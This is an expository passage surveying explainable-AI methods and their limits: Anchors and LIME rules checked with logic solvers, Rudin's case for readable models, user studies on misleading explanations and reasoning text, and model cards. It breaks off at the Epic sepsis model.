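P( prec(A) ≥ τ ) ≥ 1 − δ

The precision, prec(A), is the share of altered versions of the case, among those that satisfy A, for which the model gives the same output as before. Ribeiro and colleagues set τ to 0.95 and δ to 0.05, so they wanted 95% confidence that a rule was at least 95% precise. Among the rules that pass, Anchors prefers the one with the most coverage, which here means the share of all altered versions to which the rule applies. The search goes like this:

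1. Start with an empty rule, which applies to everything.
2. Create candidates by adding one condition taken from the case, such as the presence of the word "bad".
3. For each candidate, generate altered inputs that satisfy it, run the model on them and estimate the precision. Most of the runs go to the candidates that are hardest to rank.
4. Keep the ten most precise candidates and add another condition to each.
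5. When no remaining candidate has more coverage than the best rule that has passed, return that rule.

Anchors alters inputs differently for each type of data. In text, it swaps the words outside the rule for similar words of the same part of speech. In a table, it keeps the values named in the rule and copies the rest of the row from a real record. In an image, it keeps some patches and lays another picture over the rest.

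A rule can pass this test and still be unsound. The threshold allows the model's output to differ on up to one in twenty of the altered inputs that the rule covers. The altered inputs may also leave out whole kinds of input on which the model behaves differently. Ribeiro and colleagues claimed only that where an anchor holds, the prediction is "(almost) always the same".

By that standard the method did well. On held-out real records from three data sets, with three kinds of model, the rules had an average precision of 93.4% to 99.7%. Someone who applied LIME's formulas to every record would have been right only 66% to 81% of the time. But a single rule covered 1.1% to 28.6% of the records, depending on the data and the model.

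Coverage is lowest near the model's decision boundary. In one case, a model gave a man a 57% chance of earning more than $50,000 a year, and Anchors needed nine conditions to fix the prediction, including his country, race, education and occupation. People learn little from a rule that long except that almost any change would flip the result.

### The pit viper and the toad

*On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) illustrates the problem with a tiny model that sorts animals into seven classes. The model applies one test per class and picks the class with the highest score.

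| Class | Question | Score if yes | Score if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amphibian | Tail? | −0.0547 | 0.0079 |
| Bird | Feathers? | 0.2853 | −0.0547 |
| Bug | Six legs? | 0.1842 | −0.0552 |
| Fish | Fins? | 0.1946 | −0.0549 |
| Invertebrate | Backbone? | −0.0550 | 0.1088 |
| Mammal | Milk? | 0.3615 | −0.0537 |
| Reptile | Venomous? | 0.0290 | −0.0445 |

For a pit viper, the highest score is 0.0290, so the model calls it a reptile. Anchors explained this with the rule "no hair, no milk, no teeth, no fins, so reptile". A toad in the same data set also fits the rule, but it has no tail and isn't venomous, so its amphibian score (0.0079) beats its reptile score (−0.0445) and the model calls it an amphibian. (The paper prints the condition on teeth as "no teeth" in one place and "teeth" in another. This makes no difference, because the model doesn't use teeth.)

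Two of the four conditions, hair and teeth, have no effect on the model. They probably got into the rule because in real animals they tend to accompany features the model does use. The rule also leaves five of the model's seven questions unanswered.

Ignatiev and colleagues call a rule *optimistic* if it overclaims by covering at least one input for which the model gives a different output from the one the rule predicts. They call a rule *pessimistic* if it is sound but underclaims because an unnecessary condition makes it too narrow.

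### Checking and repairing a rule with a solver

A *logic solver* is a program that works out whether a set of constraints can all be true together. Ignatiev and colleagues used one to check rules as follows:

1. Write the model as constraints, such as "if the animal has a tail, the amphibian score is −0.0547".
2. Fix the features named in the rule and leave all the others free.
3. Add the constraint that some class other than reptile has the highest score.
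4. Ask the solver whether all of this can be true together.

If it can, the solver returns an example, such as the toad. If it can't, the rule is sound for every combination of feature values, and nobody has had to check them one by one.

To repair the rule, they start from the full description of the pit viper, which is sound but covers almost nothing. They try removing one condition at a time, using the solver to check whether the model would still always answer "reptile". They try the original rule's conditions last, to keep as many of them as possible.

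In the table, a feathered animal scores 0.2853 as a bird, so "no feathers" has to stay. "Venomous" can go, because a non-venomous animal still scores −0.0445 as a reptile, and no other class scores above −0.0537 with the viper's other features fixed. Without "venomous", the rule has to keep "tail", because a non-venomous animal with no tail would be classified as an amphibian. The repaired rule is "no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail, so reptile". It has six conditions instead of four and shares only two with the original.

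The final rule depends on the order in which the solver tries to remove conditions. If it had tried "tail" before "venomous", it would have dropped "tail" and kept "venomous", and the rule would have been just as sound. Each of these rules is an *abductive explanation*, a sound rule that would stop being sound if it lost any of its conditions. Ignatiev and colleagues had set out this approach in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*.

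A rule can meet this definition and still be narrower than the model's behaviour. The repaired rule requires an animal to have no legs because the viper has none, but the model would also classify a four-legged animal with the same other features, such as a salamander, as a reptile. A broader rule that included salamanders would still be sound because it would match the model's behaviour, even though salamanders are not reptiles.

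The researchers then ran the check on five data sets, covering income, online loans, reoffending (two sets) and credit risk. For each, they trained a model of 50 small decision trees per class and explained its prediction for every distinct record. LIME produces weights instead of rules, so they had LIME return the same number of features as a minimal sound rule for that case and treated those features as a rule.

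| Data set | Optimistic, Anchors | Optimistic, LIME | Average conditions, Anchors | Average conditions once sound and minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (*adult*) | 80.5% | 61.3% | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| Loans (*lending*) | 3.0% | 24.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Reoffending (*recidivism*) | 99.4% | 94.1% | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| Reoffending (*compas*) | 84.4% | 71.9% | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| Credit risk (*german*) | 99.7% | 85.3% | 2.2 | 9.0 |

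Pessimistic rules were much rarer, making up at most 1.7% of the Anchors rules, though 20.6% of LIME's on one of the reoffending sets. The loan data are the exception to the general failure, probably because predictions there depend mostly on one feature. Ribeiro and colleagues had found that a very high or very low credit score alone determined the prediction of a similar model.

Making a rule sound requires extra conditions, and each one reduces the rule's coverage. The credit-risk rules grew fourfold, to nine conditions out of a possible 21. Repairing one took 8.3 seconds on average, while Anchors took 0.4 seconds to produce it. The solver could also find the shortest sound rule, which averaged 6.3 conditions, but this took 63 seconds because proving that no shorter rule exists is a harder kind of problem. On the other four data sets, an ordinary repair took less than half a second.

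### Counterexamples that never occur

A single exception makes an optimistic rule fail, and the solver looks for one among all combinations of feature values, including combinations no one has seen. *Computing Rule-Based Explanations by Leveraging Counterfactuals* (Geng, Schleich and Suciu, 2022) shows how much these unseen combinations matter. Suppose a bank refuses Alice a loan and explains that it refuses everyone with ten open accounts. The bank could check this against its records, but they may contain only a few customers with ten accounts. The stricter check tries ten accounts with every possible age, income and credit score. In the paper's experiments on census data, about 87% of Anchors rules failed the stricter check, as did 97.4% of the rules from a method that checked only against existing records.

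One objection is that many of these combinations are impossible. A solver that isn't given facts about the world can return a husband who has never married as a counterexample, and a rule that is wrong only about such people does no harm. Marques-Silva (2023), in *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods*, accepts this as a possible criticism of the five-data-set results, which he helped to produce. The objection doesn't apply to the pit viper rule, because its counterexample is a toad, which is a real animal.

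One way to answer the objection is to give the solver constraints that rule out impossible inputs. Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, extracted such constraints from the data automatically, such as "if the relationship is husband, the status is married", and had the solver ignore any input that broke one. Across 62 data sets (24 original ones, some of them prepared in several ways), the share of Anchors rules that were correct rose from 24% to 74% for decision lists, from 14% to 73% for boosted trees, and from 7% to 70% for small neural networks. About two-thirds of the failures had therefore depended on excluded inputs, but more than a quarter of the rules still failed. Sound rules also became shorter, because they no longer had to hold for impossible people. For boosted trees on the census data, the average length of the shortest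 sound rules fell from 5.0 conditions to 2.8.

These figures are only as reliable as the constraints. Each constraint held without exception in the data used to find it, and on average for about 99% of new records. But each data set had nearly 2,000 constraints, and if 2,000 constraints each fail for 1% of new records, the average record breaks 20 of them. The failures may be concentrated in a few unusual records, but those records also describe real people, and the relaxed check leaves them out.

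Yu and colleagues partly deal with this by listing the constraints each explanation relied on, so that a person can reject a bad one. People can also write the constraints themselves. *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) presents a tool for doing this with decision trees. The tool can handle other models through a surrogate tree, but then its conclusions apply to the model only if the tree's fidelity is high.

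Another answer is to count the exceptions. In *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues trained small neural networks on three of the data sets that Ribeiro and colleagues had used and generated rules for 300 cases from each. For each rule, they estimated what share of all the inputs it covered got the predicted output. Anchors had reported an average precision of about 0.99. The precision estimated by counting was lower by an average of 0.13 for loans, 0.25 for reoffending and 0.34 for income, which puts the average precision for income at about 0.65. When they counted only inputs that differed from the original case in at most half of the remaining features, the gaps shrank to 0.08, 0.21 and 0.20.

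So the exceptions were common. However, the count gives every combination of values the same weight, while Anchors fills in the rest of each row from real records. A precision of 0.65 over all combinations is compatible with the roughly 96% that Ribeiro and colleagues measured on real people in the income data. Someone who expects the system to keep processing the same kinds of people can reasonably use the higher figure. That figure would be unreliable if the population changed or if applicants learned which details to alter. Rules drawn from statistical safety regions are a middle option, with a stated limit on the error rate instead of a proof.

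### Which models a solver can handle

A solver needs the whole model written as constraints, which limits the method to models of modest size. In 2023, Marques-Silva listed decision trees, decision lists, random forests and boosted trees among the models with practical methods, and neural networks among those where scale was still a problem. Proof can be faster than sampling when the model is small. The largest networks that Yu and colleagues explained had 64 units in their widest layer and used only two values for their weights, which suits a solver. Finding a sound rule took about 0.2 seconds on average across their networks, compared with 11 seconds for Anchors, most of whose rules were wrong.

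Language models have billions of parameters, and researchers who want rules for one still rely on sampling. *MAnchors* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) reports that a single Anchors explanation can take several hours in some settings. Its method speeds up the search by storing half-finished rules and adapting them to similar inputs, which made explanations of Llama 3 8B almost nine times as fast and cut the number of samples by 87%. The method still estimates each rule's precision on altered inputs and does not prove that the rule holds.

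### Rudin's argument against explaining complex models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, drew a more drastic conclusion in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). Her argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A simple explanation cannot match a complex model on every input. If it did, people could use the explanation and throw the model away.
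2. The explanation must therefore be wrong about the model somewhere.
3. Readers can't tell where. If one explanation in ten is wrong, they can't trust any particular explanation, and so they can't trust the model either.
4. For most high-stakes decisions a complex model isn't needed, because a model simple enough to read can be about as accurate, at least when the inputs are meaningful facts about a case and not, say, raw pixels.

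She concluded that people should use readable models for such decisions and stop relying on explanations of unreadable ones.

The first premise is nearly self-evident. Two models that give the same output on every input compute the same function, so if one is short enough to read, there is no reason to keep the other.

The second premise doesn't follow from the first. It holds for a surrogate that gives an output for every input, since such a surrogate is wrong wherever its output differs from the model's. But a rule can apply to only some inputs. The repaired pit viper rule is never wrong about the model because it doesn't cover most animals. The premise should be that a simple explanation either gets some inputs wrong or leaves some out.

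Rudin seems to accept silent explanations. Geng, Schleich and Suciu credit her and Yaron Shaposhnik with three conditions for a good rule: it applies to the case being explained, it has no exceptions, and it is short. Rudin and Shaposhnik's own method is the one that failed 97.4% of the time on census data. It failed because it checked rules only against the records, since checking every input would have taken too much computation. A silent rule can still be sound, but this result shows how easily a rule can look sound when it isn't.

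A rule that gives no answer outside its range helps only if readers notice when it doesn't apply. In *Nothing Else Matters*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) proposed judging explanations partly by how often people think they can predict the model and how often they are right. In their 2018 study, they asked 26 students with some training in machine learning to predict a model's outputs or answer "I don't know". On the income data, students who had seen one anchor made predictions 43% of the time and were always right. Those who had seen one LIME explanation made predictions 89% of the time and were right in 68% of those cases. After a second explanation the advantage disappeared, with anchor users right 87% of the time and LIME users 90%. On the reoffending data, however, anchor users were well ahead after two explanations, at 96% to 73%. The students mostly recognised where a rule stopped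 applying, but they had only one or two rules to keep track of.

The third premise depends on whether anyone can check the explanations. For the income model, a solver can identify the sound Anchors rules, about a fifth of the total, and the failure of the other rules is no reason to distrust these. For a model too large for a solver, readers know at best how precise the rules are on average, so Rudin's worry still applies. Her further step, from distrusting the explanations to distrusting the model, is weaker, because a bad explanation doesn't make a model less accurate. But it does leave people unable to tell where the model is accurate, which may be reason enough not to use it for a decision about bail.

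The evidence on the fourth premise is mixed. Across Yu and colleagues' data sets, decision lists (ordered if-then rules) averaged 76.5% accuracy, against 76.2% for boosted trees and 80.3% for neural networks. The comparison with boosted trees supports Rudin, but the nearly four-point gap with neural networks could matter a good deal in medicine or lending. Ribeiro and colleagues objected in 2018 that almost no readable rule-based system is suitable for text or images. Rudin's claim doesn't extend to raw images, and nobody has built a readable model that can do what a language model does.

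Marques-Silva questions whether the supposedly readable models are readable. The second line of a decision list might be "otherwise, if x2, x4 and x6 are true, output 0". That line is unsound on its own, because an earlier line may already have assigned the same input to output 1. One of his decision trees tests five features in a case where two of them settle the result. He acknowledges that the extra features do not make the explanation wrong, but they make it longer than people need. Yu and colleagues' results support his doubt. On the four data sets they report in detail, sound rules were longer for the decision lists than for the boosted trees, with 9.5 conditions against 6.0 on the reoffending data.

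That weakens the case for readable models as their own explanation. Rudin can still defend simple models on the ground that they are much easier to check. The solver needed about 2 milliseconds to find a sound rule for a decision list, compared with 80 for a boosted-tree model. When a readable model is about as accurate as a more complex one, its users can get an exact answer about its behaviour with very little computation, so they have little reason to accept an approximate account of the complex model.

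## How faithful explanations can still mislead their readers

Even if a surrogate matches its model in every case, its readers may trust a model they would reject if they could see inside it. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, built a definition around this possibility. Write B for the model and E for an explanation of it. O(E) is 1 if a reader trusts B after seeing E, and 0 otherwise. O*(B) is 1 if B really is trustworthy, and 0 otherwise. The explanation is *misleading* if

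O(E) ≠ O*(B)

The definition of a misleading explanation doesn't include fidelity, and it also covers explanations that put people off a good model. Nobody can measure trustworthiness directly, so for O*(B) Lakkaraju and Bastani used the judgement of people who had seen the model's actual rules. In practice, then, they count an explanation as misleading if it leads people to a different answer from the one they would give if they saw the model itself.

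### A perfect match that leaves out the forbidden feature

Lakkaraju and Bastani divide a model's input features into those readers want it to use (*desired*), those they object to it using (*prohibited*), and those they don't mind either way. The paper's first theorem is that an explanation can have perfect fidelity and mention only a desired feature even when the model uses only a prohibited one.

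Suppose each case consists of two numbers, x₁ (desired) and x₂ (prohibited), which are always equal. The model outputs 1 when x₂ ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise, and the explanation uses the same rule with x₁ in place of x₂. Since x₁ = x₂, the outputs agree in every case and fidelity is 100%.

Imagine a county where everyone in one ethnic group lives north of the river and everyone else lives south of it. A bail model refuses release to members of that group. The explanation "refuse release to people who live north of the river" matches the model for every resident.

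As long as the two features stay together, replacing the model with the explanation wouldn't change any decisions. But the explanation can still mislead, because a reader who sees no mention of ethnicity may wrongly conclude that the model treats the groups alike. And if a member of the group moves south, the model will still refuse release, while the explanation predicts release.

A logic solver that tries every combination of values would find that case, because it would test x₁ = 1 with x₂ = −1. The more realistic version of the check might miss it. Yu and colleagues had their solver ignore inputs that broke patterns in the data. "x₁ always equals x₂" is such a pattern, so the explanation passes as sound under that constraint.

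Real features rarely match exactly, so a second theorem deals with approximate matches. It adds up three quantities:

- e, the disagreement between the untrustworthy model and its best explanation of any kind;
- r, the disagreement between that model and the best substitute model that has the desired features and lacks the prohibited ones;
- a, the fidelity lost by requiring an explanation of the substitute to meet the same condition.

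Then some explanation has the desired features, lacks the prohibited ones, and disagrees with the original model on at most e + 2r + a of cases. The r counts twice because the argument goes from the original model to the substitute and back. If e is 1%, r is 2% and a is 1%, the total is 6%, so a reader satisfied with 94% fidelity would accept the explanation.

Both theorems show only that an explanation is *potentially* misleading. They assume that people trust a model if its explanation is faithful enough and includes the right features. It would take an experiment to find out whether people actually do.

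### The bail study

Lakkaraju and Bastani recruited 47 law students, all at least somewhat familiar with how US judges decide on bail. They showed the students the 37 features in a dataset of about 32,000 defendants and asked which a model should use and which it should leave out. The students objected most to race and gender, and most wanted the model to use prior jail terms and prior failures to appear in court.

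The researchers then built a model that did the reverse, using race and gender and ignoring the two features the students wanted. It predicted with 83% accuracy whether a defendant would flee or reoffend. It consisted of readable if-then rules, so they could show some students the model itself and find out whether they would trust it. They also generated three explanations of the model and chose which features each one contained.

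In the main test, each of 41 students saw either the model or one explanation, chosen at random, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What students saw | Race and gender | Jail terms and missed court dates | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with neither pair | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
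| Explanation with both pairs | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with only the desired pair | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

The last two explanations differ by 0.7 points in fidelity and 78 points in trust. Students' written reasons also mostly concerned whether race and gender appeared in the explanations. The researchers had told them that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, but the warning evidently didn't help much.

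Each group had only about ten students. The 9.1% is one student in eleven, and the 88% is probably eight in nine. A gap that large would arise by chance only about once in a thousand such studies, so the main result is fairly secure. The gap between 70% and 88% is not secure, because one or two people could account for it. The study therefore offers little evidence that mentioning jail terms had any effect beyond that of leaving out race and gender.

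The study also used only one model, and a yes-or-no answer can't distinguish slight confidence from strong. Lakkaraju and Bastani designed two of the three explanations to mislead, so the results show how a dishonest developer could mislead people, not how often ordinary explanations do. The substitution can also happen unintentionally, because optimizing an explanation to be short and faithful doesn't favor a prohibited feature over a harmless one that predicts the model's output equally well.

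In a follow-up, the remaining six students could query the model through an interactive tool, for instance by asking how it behaved for defendants of different races. Only one of them trusted the model. That is close to the result for students who saw the model itself, though six people are too few to establish much. It also helped that these students knew what they objected to, because interactive querying protects people only if they think to ask about the problem.

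### An experiment in which explanations did not raise trust

An earlier experiment seems to show the opposite. Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, concluded that faithful explanations can't trick people into trusting a bad model. They recruited 327 people and kept 286 valid responses. Participants labelled 15 tweets as offensive or not, then labelled them again with a model's label next to each one. The models were right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time. Some participants saw four highlighted words that drove the model's label, some saw four random words highlighted, and some saw no highlighting.

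Explanations never raised the trust people reported on a questionnaire. Average trust in the 97% model was 3.0 without highlighting and 2.7 with either faithful or random highlighting. For the 76% model, it was 2.6 without highlighting, 2.6 with faithful highlighting and 2.2 with random highlighting. For the 3% model, it was about 2 in all three conditions.

The two experiments are compatible, partly because they made different comparisons. The bail study shows that the features in an explanation matter, but it can't show whether an explanation raises trust compared with none, because every student saw either the model or an explanation.

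Participants also differed in whether they could check the model's work. Papenmeier and colleagues' participants could read the tweets and had already labelled them, so they could see that the 3% model was nearly always wrong. The law students saw no individual predictions, so they had to rely on the explanation to learn whether the model used race and gender, which was the flaw they cared about.

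*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) supports this account. When participants learned after each conversation whether an AI assistant had been right, their reliance on good and bad assistants diverged. A second experiment recruited 144 students and gave them no feedback. Their reliance didn't change systematically as they had more conversations.

In the tweet experiment, people's behaviour also differed from the trust they reported. With the 97% accurate model, participants abandoned a correct label for the model's wrong one in 36% of possible cases if they saw faithful highlighting, 17% if they saw random words, and 6% if they saw none. So the faithful explanation made the accurate model's rare mistakes more convincing, even though people who saw it reported slightly less trust. This evidence is only suggestive, because each group had around 32 people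 and the model made so few mistakes that each person had about one chance to be misled. Papenmeier and colleagues call their behavioural results ambiguous.

### Misreading an accurate explanation

An explanation can mislead even when no one is hiding anything. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) had 350 people judge whether loan applicants would repay on time, with the help of a model that was biased against women. One version of the model used gender directly. The other used the applicant's college, and attending a women's college counted against the applicant. Some participants also saw a bar chart of how much each feature contributed to the prediction. The charts were exact because the model was a simple weighted sum.

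The charts helped people notice the bias when "gender" was one of the bars. When the bar was labelled with a college instead, the charts had no detectable effect on how fair people thought the model was. One participant justified rejecting an applicant from a women's college with "The applicant didn't go to a good college". The chart accurately showed that the model used the college, but many readers didn't connect the college to gender.

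Noticing the bias didn't stop people from following it. In both versions, participants who saw charts approved fewer women than participants who didn't see them. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the charts helped people rationalise the model's decisions.

Halfway through, the researchers told participants that the model's approval rate for women was about 65% of its rate for men, and showed some of them which colleges were associated with women. In the college version, participants who also had the charts then approved more women, and their accuracy fell by about one percentage point. But their decisions were not measurably fairer than those of people who had seen neither charts nor warnings, so the warning seems mostly to have undone the effect of the charts.

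People also read things into explanations that aren't there. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, showed 200 people, most with little or no knowledge of machine learning, four kinds of accurate explanation of medical predictions. For each kind, participants judged one statement that the explanation could settle and one that it couldn't, for which the right answer was "cannot infer".

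One kind of explanation was a plot of how the prediction changes as two of a patient's measurements change. Although 85% of participants read it correctly, many also concluded that these two measurements were the most important, which the plot doesn't show. Participants were best at recognising missing information with *counterfactual* explanations, which give a change to the inputs that would flip the prediction, but even then only 39% got it right. The two kinds of explanation that participants understood best were also the two they over-interpreted most.

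People who understood the stated information well were no better at spotting what was missing. With two of the four kinds, those who drew an unsupported conclusion were significantly more confident than those who realised they couldn't draw one. This matters for any summary of a safe region, including a model card or a capability chart, because an accurate statement about some conditions can leave readers confident about others that nobody tested.

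Training in machine learning helps less than one might hope. *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) describes a study of 11 data scientists who each used one of two popular tools. One was a readable model that adds up a separate curve for each input. The other was SHAP, which divides the credit for a complex model's prediction among its inputs. The researchers had built six common problems into the exercise, and participants spotted 2.5 on average. One problem was that the researchers had changed the ages of a tenth of the high earners to 38, which made the charts spike at that age. Four of the 11 participants found the spike suspicious, while another noticed it but decided that it "makes sense".

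Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. Depending on the chart, between 1.9% and 5.6% could accurately describe what the score axis measured, and about half didn't understand it at all. Two-thirds still rated the model as more ready than not for deployment. About half of the participants had unknowingly received scrambled charts that labelled the least important features as the most important. They were less confident than the other participants that the model was reasonable, but the two groups' ratings of its readiness for deployment did not differ significantly.

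Participants read the readable model's charts more accurately than SHAP's, which somewhat supports Rudin's preference for readable models. More experienced participants were also less willing to deploy the models. The tools are now several years old, and a better tutorial might have helped participants understand the axes.

Explanations can be hardest to understand where people most need them. *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023) found that people understood SHAP explanations significantly less well for cases near a model's decision boundary. People predicted the model's behavior better when they also saw explanations of counterfactual cases and of cases the model had got wrong, especially with LIME. A summary that shows only successes may therefore teach people poorly about where a system's limits are.

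### Explanations in a language model's own words

Many language models write out reasoning before they answer, and this text looks like an explanation that needs no interpretation. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people can tell which parts of it influence later parts. They took reasoning that two models had written for simple maths problems, deleted one sentence at a time, and had the model rewrite a later sentence. If the later sentence's meaning changed, the deleted sentence had influenced it. Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 questions, each time picking the influential sentence from four.

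Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing, and none got more than 48%. On the 25 questions where at least half of the participants agreed on an answer, the most popular answer was right only about 40% of the time. For one of the models, Qwen3-32B, accuracy was 20.9%, which is worse than guessing.

The test may be harsher than it looks. In one example, the influential sentence is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", and deleting it changes what the model writes next. A reader who picks a sentence with numbers in it is wrong about what influenced the model's next sentence, but may still understand how the model got its answer. The result is strong evidence against reading the text as a record of what caused what, but weaker evidence about whether people can use the text to find mistakes.

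*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested whether 125 high-school graduates could tell if AI answers to difficult science and maths problems were correct. Half the answers were wrong, and the problems were too hard for most participants to solve themselves. Participants were split into five groups of 25, and each group saw something different alongside the answers. The middle column below is calculated from the accuracy and recall that the study reports.

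| What people saw | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.9% | 53% | 47.3% |
| Full reasoning text | 76.0% | 55% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 64.6% | 52% | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 75.0% | 58% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 47% | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning text and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only two-sided arguments help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their results only partly support this. People who saw the reasoning text judged 60.4% of answers correctly, the same as those who saw arguments for and against. People who saw no explanation did worst on the study's measure of "false trust".

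The middle column, which shows how often people accepted wrong answers, is closer to what a safety engineer would want to know. One-sided arguments raised acceptance from 53% to 58%, and two-sided arguments lowered it to 47%. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the margin of error is roughly ten points either way. Two-sided arguments look promising, but a much larger study would be needed to show that they work.

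*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a similar pattern. Explanations raised acceptance of correct AI advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, but there was no sign that they helped people reject wrong advice. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance.

How often an explanation misleads can also depend on the reader. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people made a choice, saw an AI's suggestion, and could then switch. When their first choice was right and the AI was wrong, people with no experience of AI switched 73.3% of the time if the suggestion came with a written explanation. Among people with AI experience, the figure was 36.9%, and bar charts misled them most often, at 59.0%. A developer who tested written explanations only on colleagues would probably underestimate how often they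 mislead the public.

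## Model cards and system cards as statements of scope

A model card describes the jobs a model is meant for and how it performed in tests, whereas a surrogate or a rule describes how a model reaches its outputs. The people who built the model usually write the card.

Mitchell and colleagues proposed nine sections for a model card. Under "intended use", the developer lists what the model is for and which uses are out of scope. The intended use can be broad, such as recognizing plants worldwide, or narrow, such as recognizing plants only in the Pacific Northwest. Under "factors", the developer lists what might change the model's performance, including groups of people, equipment such as the type of camera, and surroundings such as low light or humid air. The results section gives error rates for each factor and for combinations of factors.

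To show why combinations matter, Mitchell and colleagues describe a failed lawsuit against General Motors in 1976. The judges reasoned that the company could not have discriminated against Black women, since it had hired many women and many Black people. But the women it hired as secretaries were white, and the Black people it hired for its factories were men.

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" includes a sample card for a model that detects smiles in photographs of celebrities. When the model labelled older men as smiling, it was wrong much more often than with other groups. The card recommends the model for casual uses, such as finding photos of people smiling, and rules out using it to detect emotions. It also notes that the test data had no labels for race or skin type, although earlier research had found that error rates differed across such groups.

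A card like this in effect describes a safe region. Intended uses are inside it, out-of-scope uses are outside, and the results by group roughly show where the boundary runs. The status of anything the card doesn't mention is unclear. A careful reader would treat it as untested, but a hurried one will probably assume that a model that detects smiles in daylight also detects them at dusk. Participants in Xuan and colleagues' study similarly drew conclusions that an accurate explanation didn't support.

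### How a card can be wrong

A model can have high average accuracy and still do poorly on a subgroup of cases. Suppose it is right in 98% of 900 cases and in 68% of another 100. Its developer can truthfully report 95% accuracy, but someone whose cases all resemble those 100 will get a wrong answer almost a third of the time.

The configuration the developer tested may also differ from the one people use. A hospital may set an alarm at a different threshold, or a company may add filters to a language model after running the benchmarks.

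Developers can leave out a limit because they never looked for it or because they prefer not to mention it. Mitchell and colleagues tried to expose the first kind of omission by asking developers to list the factors that could affect a model's performance, list the factors they tested, and explain any differences between the two lists.

Cards also go out of date. Mitchell and colleagues' other sample card covers a model that scores online comments for toxicity. Version 1 performed badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and version 5 did much better, so a card for either version would mislead users of the other.

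Mitchell and colleagues didn't expect model cards to prevent these failures. They wrote that a card's accuracy depends on its author's honesty, and that standards strict enough to rule out misleading cards were unlikely in the near term. They also wanted outside audits.

### What developers write and leave out

In October 2022, Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, hosted 74,970 models. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) found cards for only 32,111 of them, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

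| Section of the card | Filled in, all cards | Filled in, top 100 cards |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |

Most developers described how they had built a model but not where it worked. Only 27.2% of the limitations sections discussed the model's own limits, or roughly one card in twenty overall. Among the top 100 cards, 89.2% of the limitations sections included a disclaimer, such as a note that the model isn't intended for production. A blanket warning like this can't overstate where a model is safe to use, because it rules out every use, but for the same reason it doesn't help anyone choose between uses. The evaluation sections tended to give a single figure for a whole test set, which hides poor performance on subgroups.

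Liang and colleagues identified sections by keyword, so an empty heading could count as a section. In *Responsible AI in the OSS*, Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues removed automatic filler such as "More information needed" before counting. In June 2024, 15.9% of 456,545 usable models had an evaluation and only 2.2% had anything on risks or limitations. These percentages include models with no card, but Chakraborti and colleagues report that, even after adjusting for that, risk documentation was much rarer than Liang and colleagues had found.

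The study also found that, among 7,092 open models with known size and training data, those with a published evaluation had about 2.5 times the odds of having their risks documented. (The odds are the chance that risks are documented divided by the chance that they are not.) Models trained on medical or financial data were no more likely than others to have their risks documented.

More accurate models, by contrast, were less likely to document risks. Of those models, 789 had competed on Hugging Face's leaderboard for language models, which ranked them by average score on six benchmarks. An accuracy one standard deviation higher was associated with 53.4% lower odds of documenting risks. Since 8.7% of the 789 documented any, odds that much lower would mean a rate of about 4%.

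The analysis controlled for model size, team size and several other factors, so it roughly compares models of similar size that score differently. Some of the high scorers may come from developers who cared mainly about the ranking, though the data can't show that. The result depends on only about 69 models that documented risks, and the leaderboard closed in 2024. Still, anyone who picked a model from the top of the leaderboard was less likely to find its limits documented.

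There is less evidence on what readers do with cards. Liang and colleagues added detailed cards to 42 popular models with little or no documentation, then compared their downloads over the next three weeks with those of 92 similar models. Downloads rose moderately, which suggests that a good card attracts users, but not that they read it or stay within the limits it gives. A card that properly warns people against using a model should sometimes reduce its downloads. A more useful experiment would have people read a card and then decide which tasks to give the model.

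### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells medical-record software, released a model that repeatedly scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic supplied an information sheet that served as a model card.

According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, Epic and its partner hospitals reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. AUC is the chance that the model scores a random patient who develops sepsis higher than a random patient who doesn't. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect model 1.

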